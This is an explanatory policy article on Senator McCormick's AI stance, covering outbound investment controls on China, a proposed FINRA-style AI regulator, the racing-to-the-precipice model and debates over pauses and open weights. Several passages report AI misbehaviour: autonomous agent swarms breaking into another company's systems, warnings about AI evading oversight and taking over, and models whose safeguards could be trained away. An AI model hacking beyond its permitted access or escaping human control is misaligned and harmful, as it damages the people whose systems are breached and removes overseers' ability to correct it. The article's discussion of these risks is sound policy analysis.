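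This helps explain why the Treasury wants to drop the thresholds. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) says AI is advancing too fast for any single benchmark to identify the advanced models. But a flat ban would also cover the shopping assistant, robots, self-driving cars and anything else that runs on an AI model. McCormick's support for the FIGHT China Act doesn't commit him to a flat ban, since the bill's sponsors tried to separate powerful or dangerous AI from the rest.

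The proposal also closes some ways around the rules. The fund could not buy even the camera chip company if that company were on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. A Chinese startup would find it harder to avoid the rules by moving abroad, because the Treasury would look at where it does its main business and whether someone in China can direct its management. Rhodium Group thinks officials had in mind Manus, an AI startup that moved from China to Singapore and took money from the American firm Benchmark.

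The rules were not final in early December 2026. The Treasury was taking comments until December 7 and has to finish the rules by March 13, 2027. They would not be retroactive, according to Wiley's *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026). The fund could therefore still buy its reportable stakes under the old rules if it moved quickly.

### Bridgewater's money in China

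McCormick had spent years at Bridgewater, which managed money for Chinese state investors and ran funds inside China for Chinese clients. In November 2021, while he was chief executive, The Wall Street Journal reported that the firm had raised the equivalent of $1.25 billion for its third fund in China. That made it the largest foreign manager of private funds in the country.

His opponents used this against him in both of his Senate campaigns. Trump, who had endorsed Mehmet Oz in the 2022 primary, told a Pennsylvania rally that McCormick's company had managed money for communist China. In 2024 Casey attacked Bridgewater's holdings in Chinese companies, including one that makes fentanyl for hospitals. McCormick replied that China was a small part of Bridgewater's business and that dealing with the country had taught him how to stand up to it.

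The first reply doesn't settle much, because a small part of one of the world's largest hedge funds is still a lot of money. The second is more plausible, and he had disagreed with Bridgewater's founder about Beijing's intentions. But he hasn't backed a law that would have stopped most of what Bridgewater did. The firm trades mainly in public markets, and *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026) reports that the Treasury's proposal would exclude many financial investments, including stock purchases. Someone who buys listed shares from another investor gives the company no new money and usually no advice, so there is a reason for the exclusion that has nothing to do with protecting hedge funds. But the exclusion makes Cornyn's figure of more than $1 trillion of American investment in China, which presumably includes many listed shares, a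 poor guide to how much the law will stop.

In his 2023 book, McCormick proposed a public-private fund to steer money to strategic industries at home, but Congress included nothing similar in the COINS Act. A venture fund that can't invest in a Chinese chip designer can put the money into an American one or into an unrelated industry, such as restaurants.

### Does cutting off the money work?

Chinese companies can find other investors. Cornyn told the Senate that Americans were putting close to $2 billion into critical Chinese technologies as of 2023, and he quoted a congressional commission that called the United States the most important foreign source of such investment. But the Chinese government also invests, and in May 2024 it set up a single chip fund worth 344 billion yuan, about $47.5 billion. If American investors provided only money, losing them would be an inconvenience for Chinese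 companies.

The controls therefore depend heavily on the intangible benefits. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told Wiseman and Tang that capital can speed up military capabilities "just as surely as technology transfer can." His claim is most convincing for a young company with an experienced American investor on its board, and less so for an established developer that already has customers, engineers and state support.

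Investors from other countries may also replace American ones, a problem McCormick raised about export controls in 2020. Rhodium Group reports that the Treasury worries about European drug companies buying Chinese innovations that their American competitors can't. Rhodium expects Washington to press its trading partners to adopt similar rules. The European Union began considering its own program in 2025, according to Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026).

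Bans can also deprive the United States of information. Americans who invest in Chinese companies learn what those companies are building, and the reporting rules require them to share some of that with the government. The Treasury received about 100 reports on chip and AI deals in the program's first 21 months. Cornyn had argued for reporting because policymakers couldn't do their job while they were "blind" to the money. A flat ban on AI investment would end the legal deals and the reports on them. Officials may reasonably prefer no deal to a well-documented one, but they would know less about Chinese AI startups than they do now.

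Investors also bear compliance costs. Covington wrote that their greatest difficulty in the first 11 months was getting the Treasury to explain the rules. It gave the example of a chipmaker in which a Chinese company owns a 15 percent stake and holds a board seat. The old rules wouldn't normally cover the chipmaker, but under the COINS Act an investor has to work out whether the Chinese company directs or controls it.

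Congress provided for advisory opinions and a public database of covered companies, and told the Treasury to adopt the least burdensome rules that would be effective, according to the text on CustomsMobile. The Treasury may not have the staff to do this well. Congress authorized up to $150 million for the program, but Skadden found that the department had asked for less than $10 million and seven new civilian employees.

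The Treasury has begun to enforce the rules, on a small scale. In October 2026 it announced its first penalty, a $200,000 fine against Amidi, the parent of the startup investor Plug and Play. Amidi had not reported that a Chinese fund it controlled had invested $92,478 in Noematrix, a Shanghai company that develops AI for robots (*Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026)). The fine was more than twice the investment. The proposed rules would also let the Treasury make investors sell what they had bought.

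It is much harder to tell whether the controls have slowed China. American venture investment in China fell from $32.9 billion in 2021 to $9.7 billion in 2022, according to the data firm PitchBook, but that was before Biden signed his order. Some investors may have seen the rules coming, but Beijing's crackdown on its own technology companies and a worldwide slump in venture capital also gave them reason to leave. The 100 reports don't settle the question either, because they leave out the deals that investors abandoned.

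## How does his position compare with safety-first arguments?

The export and investment controls McCormick supports address the danger of AI in Chinese hands. Safety-first arguments start from the danger that a sufficiently capable AI system could cause a catastrophe no matter who built it. Their proponents think preventing this should take priority over developing AI faster than a rival. Some of them support McCormick's cloud bill, although he says little about the danger that worries them most.

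### What he says about risk

In his July 2026 address, McCormick said he was skeptical of both "doomers" and "utopians" (Office of Senator McCormick, *Senator McCormick Unveils Vision for American AI Leadership*, 2026). He said the utopians promise "effortless abundance" and resist guardrails, while the doomers "predict mass unemployment" and sometimes seem to root against America.

McCormick uses the word "doomer" in an odd way. In debates about AI, it normally means someone who expects AI to escape human control and perhaps kill everyone, whatever they think about jobs. McCormick answered the doomers by pointing to early evidence that the companies investing most in AI are hiring, but this doesn't address the concern about extinction.

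McCormick called writing a comprehensive rulebook for AI "a fool's errand," because too much is changing and too much is unknown. He wanted any review of new models to be "swift and light," except for models that pose credible biological, cyber or nuclear risks, which "demand extraordinary scrutiny." That exception could be large. He did not say who would judge which risks are credible, or whether the scrutiny could end in an order not to release a model.

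### A FINRA for AI

McCormick also suggested, in a single sentence, that the administration and industry set standards "potentially through a FINRA-style framework." The framework would include AI labs, open-source developers, startups, investors, workers and users.

FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private nonprofit that oversees more than 3,000 American securities brokerages. Federal law requires almost every firm that sells securities to the public to join. FINRA writes rules of conduct, sets the exams that brokers must pass, inspects firms, and fines or expels those that break the rules. Its members pay for it, mostly through fees. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves most of its rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

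An AI version of FINRA could pay engineers well and update its tests faster than Congress could amend a law, which would help address McCormick's worry about how quickly the technology changes. But FINRA's power comes from the government. A brokerage that FINRA expels loses most of its business, and the SEC can step in if FINRA is too lenient with its members. McCormick did not say whether AI labs would have to join or which agency would back the new body. If membership were voluntary, a lab that disliked a ruling could leave.

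Tom Wheeler argues in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that self-regulation will not be enough to make labs act in the public interest. MIT physicist Max Tegmark wants an "FDA for AI" (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*). The FDA makes a company show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. FINRA vets brokerages before they open, but it mostly polices what they do afterward. Policing afterward may be good enough for fraud, since customers can sometimes get their money back, but it is a poor fit for a model that helps someone make a pathogen. For such models, McCormick's "extraordinary scrutiny" sounds closer to the FDA's approach.

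### Losing control

McCormick's address doesn't mention the possibility of people losing control of AI, though his exception could cover some cases. In July 2026, for example, swarms of autonomous agents built by OpenAI hacked into another company's systems. An attack like that is a cyber risk as well as a failure of control. Paul Barrett (2026) gives the episode as one reason for the public's grim mood in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*.

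He came closer to the subject on October 1, in an op-ed with John Fetterman, Pennsylvania's Democratic senator. It opens with an Anthropic employee's warning that AI could end humanity, according to the excerpt in Office of Senator McCormick's *Press Releases*. The senators wanted a bipartisan assessment of AI's risks that would start from three "inescapable realities," according to Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *Senators team up on ‘how to regulate AI’* (2026): the inevitability of AI, the race with China and "the limits of our understanding of the technology."

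The senators compared AI to a car, which needs brakes and seat belts as well as a gas pedal. That week the White House had announced a voluntary accord on internal and external safety reviews of new models. The senators called it a "positive starting point" and said more would be necessary. Their list of concerns began with children and workers, followed by the concentration of wealth.

In May, McCormick had also called AI inevitable. Downard (2026) reported in *McCormick* that when someone asked about his optimism, he said it was like asking whether he was optimistic about the sun coming up. Unlike the sunrise, AI progress depends on what people do, because companies have to buy chips and train models on them. McCormick's own chip policy assumes that a government can slow that progress, at least in China. A better version of his point is that no country can stop AI alone, because others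 would continue developing it.

### The case against racing

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple model of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some level of ability and decides how much safety to give up for speed. The fastest team wins, and its level of safety determines the chance that its AI causes a disaster for everyone, including the winner.

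Suppose one of two teams is three months ahead, and both know it. Each month of precautions removes ten percentage points of the risk of disaster, so ten months would remove all of it. If both teams think losing would be as bad as the disaster, the team behind will skip every precaution, because a disaster would be no worse for it than losing. The leader can then take only three months of precautions before the other team overtakes it, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster.

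Now suppose each team thinks a safe victory by its rival would be half as good as its own. The leader can take six months of precautions, which lowers the chance of disaster to 40 percent. The team behind could still win by taking slightly less than three months of precautions, but its AI would have at most a 30 percent chance of being safe. Letting the leader win is worth just as much to it, because that gives it a 60 percent chance of an outcome it values at half. It therefore gains nothing by taking fewer precautions in order to win.

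A longer lead helps in both cases:

| Chance of disaster | Losing is as bad as disaster | A rival's safe win is half as good as one's own |
|---|---|---|
| Three-month lead | 70% | 40% |
| Six-month lead | 40% | 0% |

In Armstrong and his colleagues' model, when two teams know each other's abilities, the leader's level of precaution equals its lead divided by the teams' "enmity," up to full safety. Enmity runs from 0, for teams that don't care who wins, to 1, for teams that think losing is as bad as disaster. They also found that adding more teams can increase the danger, and so can better information about everyone's abilities.

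McCormick's policies bear on both the lead and the enmity, though this is an inference from the model, not a position he has stated. Chip controls lengthen the American lead, which gives American developers more room for caution, but they may also raise enmity in Beijing. Talk of an existential race may raise enmity too. He and Fetterman wrote that if America ceded AI leadership to China, "we risk surrendering our way of life." In an interview with City & State (2026), he said more mildly that it would be "not good for America" if China set the rules for AI and the global economy. People will accept more risk to win if they fear for their way of life than if they only fear unwelcome rules.

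Like McCormick, the model assumes that whoever finishes first wins everything, so people who think the race has no finish line have reason to doubt both. It also assumes that precautions always slow development, but some safety work, such as getting an AI system to follow instructions reliably, improves the product.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. They conclude that it makes no difference which country builds one first. If they are right, a few more months of precautions would not help much, and the only safe choice is for everyone to stop trying to build one.

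People inside the industry have also given warnings. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, reports that Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, sees "a meaningful risk" that AI could take over within a year. She also quotes Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, who finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improves itself without any constraints. Outsiders can't easily check these personal judgments, but Wang told Congress about China's spending on AI when he ran Scale AI, so it would be strange to accuse him of rooting against America.

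### Can America spend its lead?

The usual reply to calls for a pause is that China won't stop if the United States does. A pause by one side would give away the lead, and the most powerful AI might end up with a less careful developer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes this argument seriously. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported on December 7 that he supports a pause in frontier development only if it is a verifiable global freeze that includes China.

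But a country that is ahead can also slow down a little and stay ahead. Amodei had done something like this a week earlier, announcing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. (Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. Alignment means getting a model to behave as its developers intend.) The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

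The best public Chinese models are still some months behind, so the United States can accept the delay without losing its lead. But the delay also gives the world little extra time, although Anthropic may use its six weeks well.

A larger problem is that no company controls the US lead. If Anthropic waits, OpenAI and Google are better placed to benefit than any Chinese developer. McCormick leaves out this domestic competition when he describes a race between two countries. The competition is a reason to prefer a national rule that slows every American lab at once, but such a rule would fit badly with his wish for light review.

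A lead is also worth less if rivals can copy the leader's results. The crackdown McCormick wants on distillation and the theft of American technology would therefore help the leader whether it moved cautiously or hastily.

### Why safety groups back his bill

Three of the four people who signed the February 2026 letter urging Senate leaders to pass the Remote Access Security Act came from groups that work on AI safety: Brad Carson of ARI, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network. The fourth, Chris McGuire, is at the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank.

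In their letter, they argued that Chinese developers use rented American chips to build models for the military, surveillance and competition with American companies. They cited a Georgetown study of thousands of Chinese military AI contracts, which found that nearly three-quarters of the suppliers were civilian companies with no state ownership. The letter doesn't discuss losing control of AI.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund makes a similar case in *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, which supports a separate bill to require location checks on AI chips. The Center is part of the movement behind the 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but its argument to Congress is about Chinese weapons, human rights abuses and the AI race. According to the paper, America has 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China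 has 15 percent.

These groups may be choosing arguments that appeal to senators, but they also have their own reasons to want chip controls. Compute is probably the easiest part of AI for a government to control, because training a leading model takes a large number of advanced chips, which are physical objects that very few companies can make. By contrast, researchers can publish their ideas, and anyone with a copy of a trained model can send it over the internet.

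Keeping the chips from China lengthens the American lead, which is what McCormick wants, and also limits how many developers can train a dangerous model. If governments ever agreed to a freeze, inspectors would need to know where the chips were, and the location checks that now catch smugglers could help. But a longer lead makes AI safer only if American developers use some of the extra time for precautions. If they keep going as fast as they can, chip controls won't prevent an accident in an American lab.

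McCormick's bill touches on the problem of controlling AI. His office's summary of the bill lists training "systems that evade human oversight" among the high-risk uses of remote access. But the bill covers only certain foreign customers, so it would not stop an American lab from training such a system, even though the danger doesn't seem to depend on the developer's nationality.

McCormick left this risk out in July when he named those that demand extraordinary scrutiny at home. The omission may mean little, since he was giving a speech rather than drafting a law. But he could add it without giving up much in the race with China, and doing so would bring him closer to his allies on the bill.

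### Pauses and bans

Someone can support chip controls and still want American developers to stop. In *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*, Popli (2026) reports that Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan, called on December 7 for an immediate pause on advanced AI development and data center construction, and a halt to chip sales to China. The combination makes sense in the racing model, because denying China chips gives the United States more time to pause. That time would be limited, though, and a long halt to data center construction would reduce the American lead in compute.

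Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Maura Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). It would also pause advanced AI development and outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, November 2026), which argues that the ban would cover existing systems.

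McCormick gave his address two months before the bill appeared. In it, he criticized Sanders for wanting to take half of the AI industry's equity and opposed his proposed national moratorium on data centers. He probably opposes the superintelligence ban too, though this is a guess.

McCormick and Sanders both use the word "existential," but for different dangers. In *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, Sanders asks how the country can "rush forward" when leading scientists warn of an existential risk to the human race. McCormick means the danger that China will gain supremacy over the United States. Extinction would be the greater loss, since it would also end the American way of life. But someone who thinks extinction very unlikely and a Chinese victory quite likely could still reasonably choose to race. McCormick doesn't estimate either probability in his address,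 so it doesn't explain why he weighs the two dangers as he does.

There are also many options between a ban and light review. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, thinks the United States can strengthen AI safety without losing to China, according to PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026). The Heritage Foundation's *You Don’t Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* makes a conservative version of this argument, that China won't win by having less oversight but could win if nobody uses American technology. McCormick accepts that distrust of the industry is holding back data centers, and it could hold back the use of AI models too.

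### Talks with Beijing

A global freeze would require China's agreement. Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Thorbecke (December 2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control." Kornbluh reports that Trump also said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology, which is hard to reconcile with any guardrails.

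Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (November 2026) reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* that no written statement after the talks included this.

McCormick's July address doesn't mention talks with China about AI, but his position doesn't rule them out. The United States negotiated limits on nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union while keeping advanced technology from it, and in 2023 McCormick wanted to coexist with China as well as confront it.

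If the winner of the race gains supremacy, as McCormick believes, both sides have a strong reason to cheat on an agreement, which makes it harder to trust. He doubts what Chinese companies say about their use of chips, so he would presumably want to verify what Beijing said about its training runs. Amodei also asks for verification, so they may not be far apart on this point.

### Open weights

McCormick said in July that open-weight development "must remain the default" in the United States. This is hard to reconcile with denying China "our most advanced tools," because Chinese developers can download an open-weight American model and get much of the benefit of the chips that trained it without renting or smuggling any. BIS's rules generally exempt published information, and a license requirement would achieve little once copies of a model had spread.

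There is still a case for the default, because if American companies can't find a good American model to download and customize, more of them will use Chinese ones. An open American model that is no better than China's best gives Chinese developers little they don't already have, and they would still need compute to run it for millions of users. The conflict is therefore most serious for models that are well ahead of anything in China.

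Safety-first critics also object that nobody can recall an open-weight model. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that forced Anthropic to take its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline worldwide, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic could do this because it had not published the models' weights. If it had, anyone who downloaded them could have kept running the models and trained away their safeguards.

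Five Democratic senators, including McCormick's cosponsor Chris Coons, complained that the administration's oversight was unpredictable and could push customers toward Chinese models. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown, told Fortune that this argument left out much of what attracts people to those models.

McCormick's exception for biological, cyber and nuclear risks could resolve part of the conflict. If "extraordinary scrutiny" barred labs from publishing the weights of a model that helps people make pathogens, it would keep that model from terrorists and the Chinese military. He has not said whether it would bar publication. As models improve, more of them will pose such risks, and his default would then apply mainly to weaker models that Chinese developers could probably match on their own.
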